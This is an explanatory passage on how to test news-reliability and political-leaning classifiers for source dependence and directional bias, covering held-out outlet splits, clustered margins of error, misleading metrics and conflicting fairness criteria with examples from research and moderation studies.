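Volf and Simko held out entire datasets instead of outlets. They first trained models on one dataset at a time. Across the training datasets that have a centre category, POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on political news, averaged an F1 of 81.1 on the dataset it had trained on and 46.4 on the others. They then trained on nine of ten datasets and tested on the tenth. With 10,000 texts from each dataset and tuned settings, POLITICS averaged 84.9 on the datasets it had trained on and 64.1 on the held-out one. DeBERTa large, a bigger and newer model, averaged 75.4 and 66.2.

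DeBERTa's score dropped less than half as much as that of POLITICS, but mostly because it was lower on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, DeBERTa scored only two points higher. A small drop can mean that a classifier performs well on new material or that it was mediocre on familiar material, so reports should always give the score on unseen outlets alongside the drop.

Leaving out a dataset is also a different test from leaving out an outlet. Some of the ten datasets contain politicians' tweets, podcast descriptions or short statements written by GPT-4, so the kind of text changes too. This change can even help. DeBERTa large scored 96.2 on one of the GPT-4 datasets when it had never seen that dataset, compared with 62.3 on the data it had trained on. Several of the news datasets take their labels from AllSides and probably share outlets, so a classifier may already have seen some of the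 outlets in a dataset that is new to it. Volf and Simko also used examples from the left-out dataset to choose which version of each model to keep, which inflates the result. They say further tests are needed to show whether their models learned the characteristics of particular outlets.

Two papers from 2026 report better results on unseen outlets. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, were suspicious of the 99.7% accuracy that RoBERTa had reached at separating propaganda from ordinary news. They built a much simpler classifier that combines word vectors with the article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques, and found that it scored about as well on unseen sources as on a random split. This result comes from few sources, though. All the propaganda came from five sites that appeared after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the English mainstream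 articles came from 11 outlets. The researchers ran each experiment five times with different random starting points for training but the same test sources, so their average doesn't show how the classifier would have done with other sources held out.

Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, labelled each article by the party of the politician who had shared it on Twitter, and trained RoBERTa to predict that label. Two articles from the same newspaper can carry different labels, so recognising the newspaper helps the classifier less. When they divided the articles by outlet, in five different ways, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 76.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of each party's articles that it classifies correctly, so guessing would give 50%.

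The result matters because they then applied the classifier to more than nine million newspaper articles and followed journalists who changed employers. On average, a journalist's measured slant moved 77% of the way from the old newspaper's average to the new one's. If the classifier mostly recognised house style, some of that movement could come from new copy-editors and a new page layout. The 76.9% score on unfamiliar newspapers makes this less of a worry, because a classifier that knew only its training newspapers couldn't have scored so well on others. It doesn't remove the worry, because a classifier can judge new outlets fairly well and still rely on house style for outlets it knows. Measuring that reliance requires comparing its scores on familiar and unfamiliar outlets.

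### How much are 1,200 articles from 12 outlets worth?

Each outlet makes up 8.3% of Baly and colleagues' test set, even though the set looks large. If BERT had classified every article from one more outlet correctly instead of incorrectly, its accuracy would have risen from 36.75% to about 45%, above the 41.67% from always guessing the most common label.

Articles from one outlet tend to succeed or fail together, because they share a style and usually a label. Statisticians describe this with a within-group correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, knowing that the classifier got one of an outlet's articles right is no help in predicting whether it got the next one right. At ρ = 1, it gets all of an outlet's articles right or all of them wrong. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of the accuracy. With *m* articles per outlet, it is

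1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.3 and the test set has 100 articles per outlet, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. Dividing 1,200 by 30.7 gives 39, so the test set provides about as much information as 39 articles from 39 different outlets. This number depends heavily on the assumed ρ. It is 110 if ρ is 0.1 and 24 if ρ is 0.5.

If the 1,200 articles were independent, the 95% margin of error around BERT's 36.75% would be 2.7 points. With the equivalent of 39 independent articles, it is about 15 points, giving a range of roughly 22% to 52%. The finding that BERT did worse than always guessing the most common label is therefore uncertain. Kamal and colleagues' 51.6% also falls just inside the range, so the choice of outlets alone could explain much of the difference between the two papers.

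If the scores on the two splits are treated as independent, the 43-point drop has a margin of error of about 20 points, so even the low end is a loss of more than 20 points. This is evidence that BERT depended on having seen the outlets, although "43 points" is too precise an estimate of the effect.

Narrowing the range requires more outlets, because collecting more articles from the same 12 would hardly help. Even with a million articles from each, a ρ of 0.3 would limit the test to the equivalent of 12 / 0.3 = 40 independent articles.

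When a collection has few outlets, a tester can at least repeat the split with different outlets held out. Over five splits by Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa's accuracy on unseen websites ranged from below 60% to above 90%, with a standard deviation of 11.91 points. A team that made only one split could have reported either that the problem was minor or that the classifier was almost useless. Even with five runs, the average of 80.36% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points. That margin is rough because the splits reuse the same websites and so aren't fully independent.

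Another remedy is to resample by outlet. The tester draws 12 outlets at random from the 12 in the test set, allowing repeats, so some outlets count more than once and others not at all. The tester then recalculates the accuracy, repeats both steps a thousand times or more, and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) resampled whole web domains 1,000 times because documents from one outlet aren't independent. With only a dozen outlets, the range tends to be too narrow, but resampling by outlet is still far better than resampling individual articles.

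Resampling articles can give a precise estimate of how a classifier would do on more articles from the same sources, but not of how it would do on other sources. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news. On a random split, the best classifier had an F1 of 0.9905, and resampling gave a 95% range from 0.9883 to 0.9928. But the marker "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A program that only searched for that marker would be right about 99.6% of the time over the whole collection.

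### Topic, date and the mix of labels

Holding out an outlet from training also removes the topics it covers, the period its articles come from, and its share of the labels. Any of these could lower the test score, even if the classifier doesn't recognise outlets.

Differences in topic are the most obvious possible explanation for lower accuracy on unseen outlets. When Zhou and colleagues looked at which titles RoBERTa got right, they found many words from sport, while the words in its mistakes came mostly from political news. If the held-out outlets covered less sport, that alone would lower accuracy. The 2020 experiment is fairly well protected against this problem because AllSides collects coverage of each story from several sides, and the training sets for both splits covered the same number of topics, 108. The media-based training set was about 14% smaller, but that is a weak explanation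 for BERT losing more than half its accuracy.

Publication dates matter because outlets report the same events at the same time. In the collection that Zhou and colleagues used, over 60 sources ran more than 100 articles about the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico in two days of October 2018. A classifier might memorise the event and its label instead of assessing the text. To check, the researchers tested their 2018 models on each month of 2019 and found no clear link between accuracy and the time elapsed. They warn that more powerful models might still memorise events, and they advise splitting data by date as well as by outlet.

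The mix of labels can shift too. In the fake news collection, 46.1% of the test articles were fake on the random split, but only 11.9% were when the auditors separated the topics instead. A classifier that caught 95% of fake articles and wrongly flagged 5% of real ones in both tests would have an F1 for fake news of 0.95 on the first and 0.82 on the second, because the larger share of real articles produces more false positives for every fake article caught. Balancing the labels or using the same test articles in both conditions avoids this.

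Distant supervision mislabels some articles because it gives each one its outlet's label. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was reliable, but the dataset labels it unreliable because it appeared in the Daily Mail. A classifier trained on other Daily Mail articles could match that label by recognizing the outlet. A classifier that had never seen the Daily Mail and judged the text on its merits would be marked wrong. Part of the drop in score on unseen outlets therefore occurs because the classifier can no longer reproduce labeling errors, and even a perfect judge of articles would score below 100%. The score on unseen outlets somewhat understates how well a classifier judges text, but the score on familiar outlets is still inflated by reproducing those errors.

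### Source dependence without a direction

None of these complications explains the main finding. In the 2020 experiment, BERT's accuracy on the same test articles more than doubled when other articles from their 12 outlets were added to the training data. Together with the shuffled-label test, in which a classifier could succeed only by recognising websites, this is very direct evidence of source dependence. The size of the effect varies with the model, the labels and, above all, the number of training outlets.

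The gap does not show which political side benefits. BERT got 759 of the 1,200 articles wrong on the media-based split. Its MAE of 0.90 means that those mistakes added up to about 1,080 steps on the left-centre-right scale, so it must have labelled roughly 320 articles as the opposite side. The scores from always guessing the most common label imply that the test set had about 500 articles from one side, 400 from the other and 300 from the centre, so either side could have supplied all 320. BERT's accuracy and MAE would have been the same whether it called 320 left-wing articles right, 320 right-wing articles left, or 160 of each.

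## How can a classifier be accurate overall and still favour one side?

In a test set with articles from the left, centre and right, overall accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on each group, weighted by the group's share of the articles. A group with few articles has little effect on this average, so a classifier can do badly on that group and still get a high score.

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 reliable articles, all of which it ought to pass:

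| Outlet's leaning | Reliable articles | Passed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 600 | 558 (93%) | 42 (7%) |
| Left | 250 | 215 (86%) | 35 (14%) |
| Right | 150 | 118.5 (79%) | 31.5 (21%) |
| All | 1,000 | 891.5 (89%) | 108.5 (11%) |

The half articles are expected values. Overall, the classifier gets about 89% of the articles right (0.60 × 93% + 0.25 × 86% + 0.15 × 79%), but it wrongly flags right-leaning articles three times as often as centrist ones. Right-leaning articles make up 15% of the total but 29% of those wrongly flagged. The mix of 600, 250 and 150 is invented, while the three percentages are rounded from results that Verhoeven and colleagues obtained on *misinfo-general*, their reliability benchmark.

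With this mix, each percentage point of accuracy lost on right-leaning articles lowers overall accuracy by only 0.15 points. If the classifier passed only half of the reliable right-leaning articles, no better than chance, its overall accuracy would still be about 85%. Choosing between classifiers by overall accuracy can also widen the gap. Suppose a developer trains a second version that passes 97% of centrist articles, 86% of left-leaning ones and 70% of right-leaning ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which looks like a small improvement, but it wrongly flags right-leaning articles ten times as often as centrist ones.

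Overall accuracy also changes with the mix of articles, even when the classifier stays the same. With 150 centrist, 250 left-leaning and 600 right-leaning articles, the first version would score 83%.

Macro F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) don't solve this problem, because the categories in this task are "reliable" and "unreliable", and both metrics pool left, centre and right within each category.

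Even accuracy broken down by leaning can hide a directional bias. For example, a classifier might be tested on 100 reliable and 100 unreliable articles from each side. On the left, it flags 5 reliable articles as unreliable and misses 25 unreliable ones. On the right, it flags 25 reliable articles and misses 5 unreliable ones. It is 85% accurate on both sides, but its errors favour left-leaning articles. This difference shows up only in the false positive and false negative rates.

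### Results by leaning on a real benchmark

Verhoeven and colleagues trained a common type of baseline classifier on their benchmark, *misinfo-general*, and used information about the publishers to look for weaknesses. They concluded that the usual classification metrics don't necessarily reveal those weaknesses. According to the description that accompanies the data, they had masked web addresses, Twitter handles and each publisher's references to itself before training, so the classifier couldn't identify an outlet by its name.

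For reliable outlets, the median predicted accuracy was highest in the centre and lowest on the right:

| Leaning of reliable outlets | Median predicted accuracy | Error | Error relative to centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 92.90% | 7.10% | 1.00 |
| Left | 86.22% | 13.78% | 1.94 |
| Right | 79.03% | 20.97% | 2.95 |

The last column divides each group's error by the error of a reference group. If *A* is accuracy, the relative error of group *g* is

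(1 − *A*<sub>g</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>reference</sub>)

The ratio of errors on the right to errors in the centre is 20.97 / 7.10 = 2.95, or 195% more errors on the right. In the rounded example, the ratio to the centre is 21 / 7 = 3 for the right and 14 / 7 = 2 for the left.

Comparing accuracies instead of errors makes the gap look much smaller. The classifier passes reliable right-leaning articles 85% as often as reliable centrist ones (79.03 / 92.90), but it wrongly flags them about three times as often. The error ratio is closer to what a publisher cares about, but it can exaggerate the gap when errors are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.2% of one side's articles and 0.1% of the other's would have a relative error of 2, though hardly anyone would notice the difference. It's best to give the ratio together with the difference in percentage points, which here is about 14 more wrong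 flags per 100 reliable articles.

The centre is also a questionable reference group for measuring directional bias. Reliable outlets on both sides do worse than centrist ones, so the left shares some of the right's disadvantage. Comparing the right with the left removes this shared part and gives a relative error of 20.97 / 13.78 = 1.52. The gap is 7 points, which is still large but half the gap between the right and the centre.

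Medians don't combine like averages, so weighting these figures by each side's number of articles doesn't give the classifier's overall accuracy. They also don't show how much accuracy varies among outlets on the same side. A median of 79% could describe right-leaning outlets that all sit near 79%, or a group with many far above it and many far below. The causes of the right's disadvantage, and whether it is unfair, are separate questions.

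### Training without one side

Verhoeven and colleagues also tested classifiers trained without articles from one political side. In one test, they trained on articles from centrist and right-leaning publishers and tested on every article from left-leaning publishers. In the other, they trained on the centre and the left and tested on the right. They ran both tests separately for each year from 2017 to 2022.

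The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell from 0.49 to 0.30 when the left was missing from the training data, and from 0.56 to 0.19 when the right was missing. A classifier trained only on the centre and the left therefore had little ability to judge the reliability of sources on the right.

Some of each loss is unrelated to politics, because the outlets on the missing side were also new to the classifier. But the loss was only 0.11 in the earlier test on unseen publishers of any leaning. Although that test used smaller publishers, unfamiliar outlets alone can't easily explain a loss of 0.37 on the right. At least part of what the classifier learned about reliability seems to apply to only one side.

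The MCC doesn't show which kind of mistake increased, but the F1 scores for the two categories give a hint. When the training data had no left-leaning articles, F1 rose for reliable left-leaning articles and fell for unreliable ones. A natural explanation is that the classifier had learned to recognise unreliable articles by features common on the right, so it labelled most left-leaning articles reliable, whether or not they were.

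That explanation may be right, but the same pattern can appear when the classifier's behaviour doesn't change at all. Take a classifier that always catches 60% of unreliable articles and always wrongly flags 10% of reliable ones, and apply it to two collections of 1,000 articles:

| Share of unreliable articles | F1, reliable | F1, unreliable | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
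| 10% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The second collection contains fewer unreliable articles, which raises F1 for reliable articles and lowers both F1 for unreliable articles and the MCC.

The share of unreliable articles probably does differ between the two political sides. Among the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) places clearly on one side, at most about 16% on the left and 30% on the right have low credibility. These are shares of outlets in 2026, and the benchmark contains articles from 2017 to 2022, so its exact shares will be different. But if unreliable articles are rarer on the left, that alone accounts for some of the change in F1. Leaving the right out of training also removes more unreliable outlets than leaving out the left, so the classifier has fewer unreliable articles to learn from, which could explain some of the larger loss on the right.

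False positive and false negative rates for each side would mostly settle whether the classifier favours one, because they don't depend on the share of unreliable articles. If the classifier too readily labelled left-leaning articles reliable, its false positive rate on those articles would fall and its false negative rate would rise.

### Errors measured against imperfect labels

A "false positive" in this benchmark is an article that the classifier flagged even though MBFC rates its outlet as reliable. The article could still be unreliable. Suppose that 10% of articles from reliable right-leaning outlets are unreliable, compared with 2% from reliable centrist ones, and that the classifier catches all of them. It flags 21 of every 100 right-leaning articles, but 10 of those flags are correct, so the true false positive rate is 11 out of 90, or 12%. It flags 7 of every 100 centrist articles,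 2 of them correctly, so the true rate is 5 out of 98, or 5%. The relative error falls from 3 to about 2.4.

These numbers are made up, and different ones could widen the gap. For example, if the undeserving articles were mostly on the left, correcting the labels would increase the right's relative disadvantage. But the calculation shows that differences in label quality can change the size of the gap a good deal without removing it.

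Media Bias/Fact Check has called some sources Questionable for extreme bias alone since at least *The Making of a Questionable Source* (2017). An outlet with accurate but fiercely partisan articles may therefore count as unreliable. This also makes it less clear what counts as a classifier's mistake. If a classifier flags a similar article from a slightly milder outlet, the benchmark records a mistake, although the two outlets may differ more in tone than in accuracy.

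Timing also adds some noise. *misinfo-general* applies the latest MBFC labels available in 2024 to articles going back to 2017. An outlet that was careful in 2017 but started publishing conspiracy theories in 2021 would have its early articles labelled unreliable. *misinfo-general* reports that MBFC seldom changes its labels, so this probably affects few outlets, but it would distort the comparison if outlets on one side had changed more than those on the other.

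Lin and colleagues found high correlations between different sets of quality ratings, but these correlations don't show that the raters make as many mistakes on the left as on the right.

Many unreliable outlets also have no leaning label, so they drop out of any comparison between left and right. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) used 3,211 news domains, mainly from MBFC, but only 2,629 had a political label. The unreliable domains with a label were overwhelmingly on the extreme right. Because the others had none, it was difficult to design changes to search rankings that were both effective and politically fair. In MBFC's own 2026 counts, 3,160 sources have low credibility, but only 1,758 of them are classed as left-leaning or right-leaning. False negative rates for the two sides would together cover little more than half of the sources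 that a classifier is meant to catch.

### When the metrics disagree

The usual metrics for classifiers that predict leaning sometimes rank the same models differently. Kamal and colleagues tested BERT on unseen outlets with different inputs. One version used the article, another used only the Wikipedia page of the outlet that published it, and a third used both. The full model added information about the article's topics learned from American presidential debates. The last column below is calculated from their results.

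| Input | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Mean absolute error (MAE) | Left–right reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 51.6% | 0.480 | 0.591 | 10.7% |
| Wikipedia page | 56.2% | 0.404 | 0.563 | 12.5% |
| Article and Wikipedia page | 68.5% | 0.629 | 0.601 | 28.6% |
| Article, Wikipedia page and topics | 73.0% | 0.729 | 0.368 | 9.8% |

The version that used only Wikipedia had higher accuracy but lower macro F1 than the version that used only the article. It probably did well on a large category and poorly on at least one other. Kamal and colleagues present the higher accuracy as evidence that Wikipedia reduces political bias, but whether the result is an improvement depends on the metric.

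This version of the classifier does not take the article as input, so one error about a large outlet can misclassify hundreds of articles in the same direction. Of the 389 outlets, 65 had no Wikipedia page. Obscure outlets are the most likely to lack both a page and a political rating.

Adding the Wikipedia page to the article raised accuracy by 17 points and made the MAE slightly worse. Fewer mistakes can produce a larger total error only if the remaining mistakes are more serious. With left, centre and right numbered 0, 1 and 2, every wrong answer is either one step or two steps from the truth. The share of wrong answers is 1 − accuracy, and the MAE counts each two-step mistake twice. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the share of articles that the classifier moved all the way from one side to the other:

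reversals = MAE − (1 − accuracy) = MAE + accuracy − 1

The share of articles reversed by the article-only version is 0.591 + 0.516 − 1 = 0.107, or about 11%. These reversals are a little over a fifth of its mistakes. For the version with the Wikipedia page, the share is 0.601 + 0.685 − 1 = 0.286. Its total error rate is 31.5%, so about nine in ten of its mistakes are reversals. A news aggregator that wanted to avoid presenting right-wing articles as left-wing might prefer the article-only version, even though it is less accurate overall.

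These figures need some caution, because the paper's comparison table contains at least one impossible row. It lists an earlier Wikipedia-based model with an accuracy of 49.75% and an MAE of 0.32. About half of that model's answers were wrong, and every wrong answer is off by at least one step, so its MAE can't be below 0.50. The row with 28.6% reversals is suspicious too. It lists a precision of 0.5535, a recall of 0.6835 and a macro F1 of 0.629. If the precision and recall are plain averages over the three categories, as macro F1 is, the macro F1 can't exceed 0.612. The paper may have mixed two ways of averaging, or one of the numbers may be wrong. The large rise in accuracy is probably real, because the full model also did much better than the article-only version, but the large rise in reversals could be a reporting error.

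Like the MAE itself, the share of reversals doesn't show their direction.

### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A classifier has the most extreme directional bias when it labels every article "left" or every article "right". Such a classifier has learned nothing, but its scores can be mistaken for those of a weak model, so it helps to know how to recognise them.

Suppose the classifier always answers "left" and a share *a* of the test articles really are left-wing. Its accuracy is *a*. For the left category, its precision is also *a*, because that share of its "left" answers is correct, and its recall is 1, because it finds every left-wing article. F1 for the left is therefore

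2 × *a* × 1 / (*a* + 1) = 2*a* / (1 + *a*)

It never gets a centrist or right-wing article right, so F1 for each of those categories is 0 by convention. The average over the three categories is

macro F1 = 2*a* / (3(1 + *a*))

In the 2020 experiment by Baly and colleagues, the rule that always picked the most common label had an accuracy of 41.67%. For that accuracy, the formula gives a macro F1 of 0.1961, which matches the score of 19.61 out of 100 that they reported. Accuracy can be misleading on an unbalanced test set. If 60% of the articles are right-wing, always answering "right" gives an accuracy of 60% but, by the same formula, a macro F1 of only 0.25.

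The same formula supports the earlier suspicion that training failed for RoBERTa, one of two other language models that Kamal and colleagues tried in place of BERT. For RoBERTa's accuracy of 0.361 when reading only the article, the formula gives a macro F1 of 0.722 / 4.083 = 0.177, and the paper reports 0.176. The precision and recall columns also fit a model that always gives the same answer. Such a model finds all of one category and none of the other two, so its average recall is 1/3. Its average precision is a third of its accuracy, or 0.120. The paper reports both numbers, though it seems to have swapped the columns.

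If RoBERTa had labelled every article "centre", every mistake would have been one step and the MAE would have been 1 − 0.361 = 0.639. The paper reports an MAE of 0.963, so RoBERTa must have labelled them all "left" or all "right". By the reversal formula, the share of articles on the opposite side is 0.963 + 0.361 − 1 = 0.324.

DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, produced a similar row even with the Wikipedia pages and topics added:

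| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 reported | Macro F1 for a constant answer | MAE | Share on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, article only | 0.361 | 0.176 | 0.177 | 0.963 | 0.324 |
| DistilBERT, all inputs | 0.323 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 1.036 | 0.359 |

If RoBERTa and DistilBERT were tested on the same articles, they almost certainly favoured opposite sides. The side RoBERTa predicted made up 36.1% of the articles and the other side 32.4%. The side DistilBERT predicted made up 32.3% and the other side 35.9%. Apart from rounding, these are the same two groups in reverse. One model apparently labelled every article as left and the other labelled every article as right, yet their accuracies differ by less than four points and their MAEs by 0.07. Judged only by the published scores, they would look like two similar, mediocre classifiers.

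DistilBERT's training probably failed in the experiment by Kamal and colleagues, who conclude instead that the model could not reduce political bias in their setup. They tried two versions that encode topics differently, and the results are identical in every column, which would be very unlikely if the classifiers had learned anything. A competing system in their comparison, with an accuracy of 0.324 and a macro F1 of 0.161, seems, like DistilBERT, to give every text the same label, so beating it means very little.

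### Averaging over articles or over outlets

The error rate for each side can depend on whether the tester averages across articles or outlets. Suppose ten reliable right-leaning outlets published 1,000 articles. One large outlet published 820, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them. The other nine published 20 each, and the classifier wrongly flags half of their articles. The error rate is 13.1% averaged across articles and 45.5% averaged across outlets.

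The false positive rate is 13% averaged over articles, (41 + 90) / 1,000, and 45.5% averaged over outlets, (5% + 9 × 50%) / 10. The first figure is the chance that the classifier wrongly flags an article picked at random. The second is the average rate for an outlet picked at random, and it is high because nine of the ten outlets have half their articles wrongly flagged. If the left's articles were spread more evenly over its outlets, which side the classifier treats worse could depend on the average used.

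A platform that wants to know how many good articles its readers miss should average over articles, ideally weighting each one by how many people would have seen it. The average over outlets is more relevant to complaints from publishers, but small outlets have noisy rates. The false positive rate of an outlet with two articles in the test can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, yet it counts as much as the rate of an outlet with thousands. Testers can set a minimum number of articles per outlet, provided they report how many outlets this removes from each side.

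The number of outlets also limits what a gap in error rates can show. If each outlet supplied 15 of the 1,000 articles in the opening example, 10 outlets would be on the right and 40 in the centre. With the within-outlet correlation of 0.3 used earlier, the 150 right-leaning articles carry about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the 600 centrist articles about as much as 115. The 14-point gap between error rates of 21% and 7% then has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points, so even this threefold difference could be due to chance in which outlets were included in the test.

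### What a report should include

To reveal directional bias in a reliability classifier, a report should give the following for the left, the centre and the right separately:

- the number of outlets, and the number of reliable and unreliable articles
- the false positive rate and the false negative rate, at the threshold the operator will actually use
- both rates averaged over articles and over outlets, with margins of error that allow for articles from the same outlet behaving alike
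- both rates for outlets that supplied training articles and for outlets that didn't

It should also state who assigned the leaning and reliability labels and when, and how many outlets have no leaning label.

For a classifier that predicts leaning, a confusion matrix is enough. Its nine counts give the accuracy, macro F1 and MAE, and show how far and in which direction the classifier shifted each side's articles. Separate matrices for seen and unseen outlets would show whether that shift differs between the two. Such a matrix for RoBERTa would probably have had only zeros in two of its three prediction columns.

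## Are unequal results unfair when the two sides' content differs?

Many American conservatives regard unequal moderation as proof of bias. President Donald Trump and other prominent Republicans frequently equate content moderation with censorship of conservatives, according to Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer regulator behind the inquiry, has also equated the two.

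Unequal flagging may be evidence of bias even if nobody intended to favor a side. Outsiders usually can't see deleted posts or the reasons for deleting them, so they can often check only the outcome. The people who decide what counts as unreliable or hateful may also lean to one side, and a classifier trained on their labels can repeat that slant. A platform could also treat all vaccine posts alike and still flag one side more, because it flags false claims about vaccines but ignores false claims about nuclear power.

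The opposing argument is that a neutral rule gives unequal results whenever one side publishes more of what the rule targets. Suppose that 10% of left-leaning articles and 30% of right-leaning ones are unreliable, and that a classifier flags 80% of unreliable articles and 5% of reliable ones on both sides. It flags 12.5% of the left's articles (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5%) and 27.5% of the right's. The classifier meets the separation criterion because its error rates are the same for both sides, but it fails independence because it flags unequal shares of their articles. To flag equal shares, it would have to miss more unreliable articles from the right or flag more reliable ones from the left.

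Each argument depends on facts about the content and about the people who judged it. Most of the evidence comes from whole moderation systems, in which software, paid reviewers and user complaints all affect what happens to a post, so it can't show whether any single classifier is biased.

### Suspensions on Twitter

Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and three colleagues tested the second argument in a paper in *Nature*, which Mosleh (2024) summarises in *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded what each person shared in the month before the election. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

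The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. To measure quality, the researchers asked eight professional fact-checkers how trustworthy each of 60 sites was. These were the 20 sites with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news).

The two ratios are very close, but that doesn't show that Twitter suspended people for sharing these links. Twitter also suspended accounts for spam and threats, and the two groups may have differed in those as well. Mosleh and colleagues argue only that the gap in suspensions isn't evidence of bias, because a neutral policy could have produced it. They don't rule out that Twitter was also biased. Rand says their point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and had more accounts suspended.

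People who post campaign hashtags don't represent Americans in general. Still, the researchers found a similar link between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets covering 2016 to 2023 and people from 16 countries.

The difference in how many false claims conservatives and liberals share may depend on how polarised the setting is. *Conservatives share more false claims in polarized settings, research reveals* (Dolan, 2025) describes work at the University of California, Irvine, in which the gap nearly disappeared in less polarised settings. A platform that justifies unequal flagging with data from an election campaign therefore needs to check whether the difference still exists a year later.

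### Removed comments on YouTube

In *Bias Misperceived* (2019), Jiang, Robertson and Wilson examined 84,068 comments under 258 YouTube videos. They compared copies of the comments from January and June 2018 and counted those missing from the later copy as removed. They classed each video as left or right according to whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share its publisher's website on Twitter. By June, 2.35% of comments were missing under left-leaning videos and 4.20% under right-leaning ones, a 79% higher rate.

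But the comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swear words, and the videos themselves had more dislikes and were more often false according to fact-checkers. The researchers therefore used characteristics like these to estimate each comment's propensity score, the probability that it came from a right-leaning video. They matched each comment with the two comments from the other side that had the closest scores, and compared removal rates again. The estimated rates were now 2.51% on the left and 2.52% on the right, a difference of 0.01 percentage points with a 95% range from −0.17 to 0.16.

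*Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2020), a later paper by the same researchers, applies fairness criteria to the same data. Independence fails because the raw removal rates differ, but separation holds because the rates do not differ once matched. The researchers prefer separation because moderators are supposed to remove toxic comments, so equal removal rates would be the wrong goal if one side's videos attract more toxic comments.

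Separation normally compares items with the same true label, but nobody had judged whether each of these comments deserved removal. Jiang and colleagues instead compared comments with similar "justifiable" characteristics, so their result depends on how well those characteristics justify differences in removal. Hate speech clearly does, but some of the others are harder to defend. The researchers chose eight categories of words because the categories predicted removal, and these include emojis and the names of American cities and states, which YouTube does not prohibit. Dislikes are also a questionable control. If political opponents organise to dislike and report a channel's videos, adjusting for dislikes would hide some of the unfair treatment that a test for bias should detect.

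The margin of error is probably too narrow as well. The collection has about 326 comments per video, and comments under one video share an audience and an uploader. A within-video correlation of only 0.01 would roughly double the margin, though it would still be far smaller than the original gap of 1.85 points.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody outside YouTube knows whether an algorithm, a YouTube reviewer, the uploader or the commenter removed each comment. The raw gap therefore does not show that YouTube removed more comments by conservatives. Jiang and colleagues simulated cases in which commenters had deleted up to half of the missing comments themselves, and still found no political difference. But they assumed that commenters deleted their own comments equally often under left-leaning and right-leaning videos. The political leaning is also that of the video, not the commenter, so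 some of the comments missing from right-leaning videos may have come from left-wing critics.

Human moderators can be biased. ScienceUpFirst's *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* describes research that found political bias in what Reddit moderators removed. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on a debate group on Ravelry, a knitting website, where comments with unpopular views were more likely to be removed, although the effect was tiny compared with the total amount of moderation.

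### Why the fairness criteria conflict

Even if everyone agreed on which articles were unreliable, people on the left and right could still disagree about whether a classifier treated the two sides equally, and both could cite correct figures.

A similar dispute arose in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was correct equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* how both could be right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ, a program whose high-risk ratings are correct equally often for both groups can't also have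 equal error rates.

The reason is a formula that links four quantities. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the precision, FNR the miss rate and FPR the false positive rate. Then

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate follows from counting articles. Of *N* articles, *pN* are unreliable, and the classifier catches *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so there are *pN*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV) / PPV false positives. Dividing by the number of reliable articles, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the rate.

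Take 1,000 articles from each side, with base rates of 10% and 30%, a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable articles | 100 | 300 |
| Unreliable articles caught | 80 | 240 |
| All flagged articles | 100 | 300 |
| Reliable articles wrongly flagged | 20 | 60 |
| All reliable articles | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

A flagged article is equally likely to be unreliable whether it leans left or right, and the classifier catches the same share of unreliable articles on both sides. But it wrongly flags reliable right-leaning articles at nearly four times the rate of reliable left-leaning ones, because the right has three times as many false positives and fewer reliable articles.

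The developer can remove this gap only by creating another one. If the developer lowers the right's false positive rate to 2.2% and keeps precision the same, the classifier would catch only 62 of the right's 300 unreliable articles, a miss rate of 79%. The developer could instead let precision differ, as in the opening example, where the classifier has a false positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20% on both sides. Its precision is 64% on the left and 87% on the right. Left-leaning publishers could then complain that more than a third of the flags on their side are wrong, compared with about one in eight on the right.

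Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the best choice in some cases, and notes that a developer can produce it by setting a different threshold for each group. In a political classifier, that would mean treating two articles with the same score differently because of their publishers' leaning. Under Peters's definition of political bias, that could count as unfair in itself.

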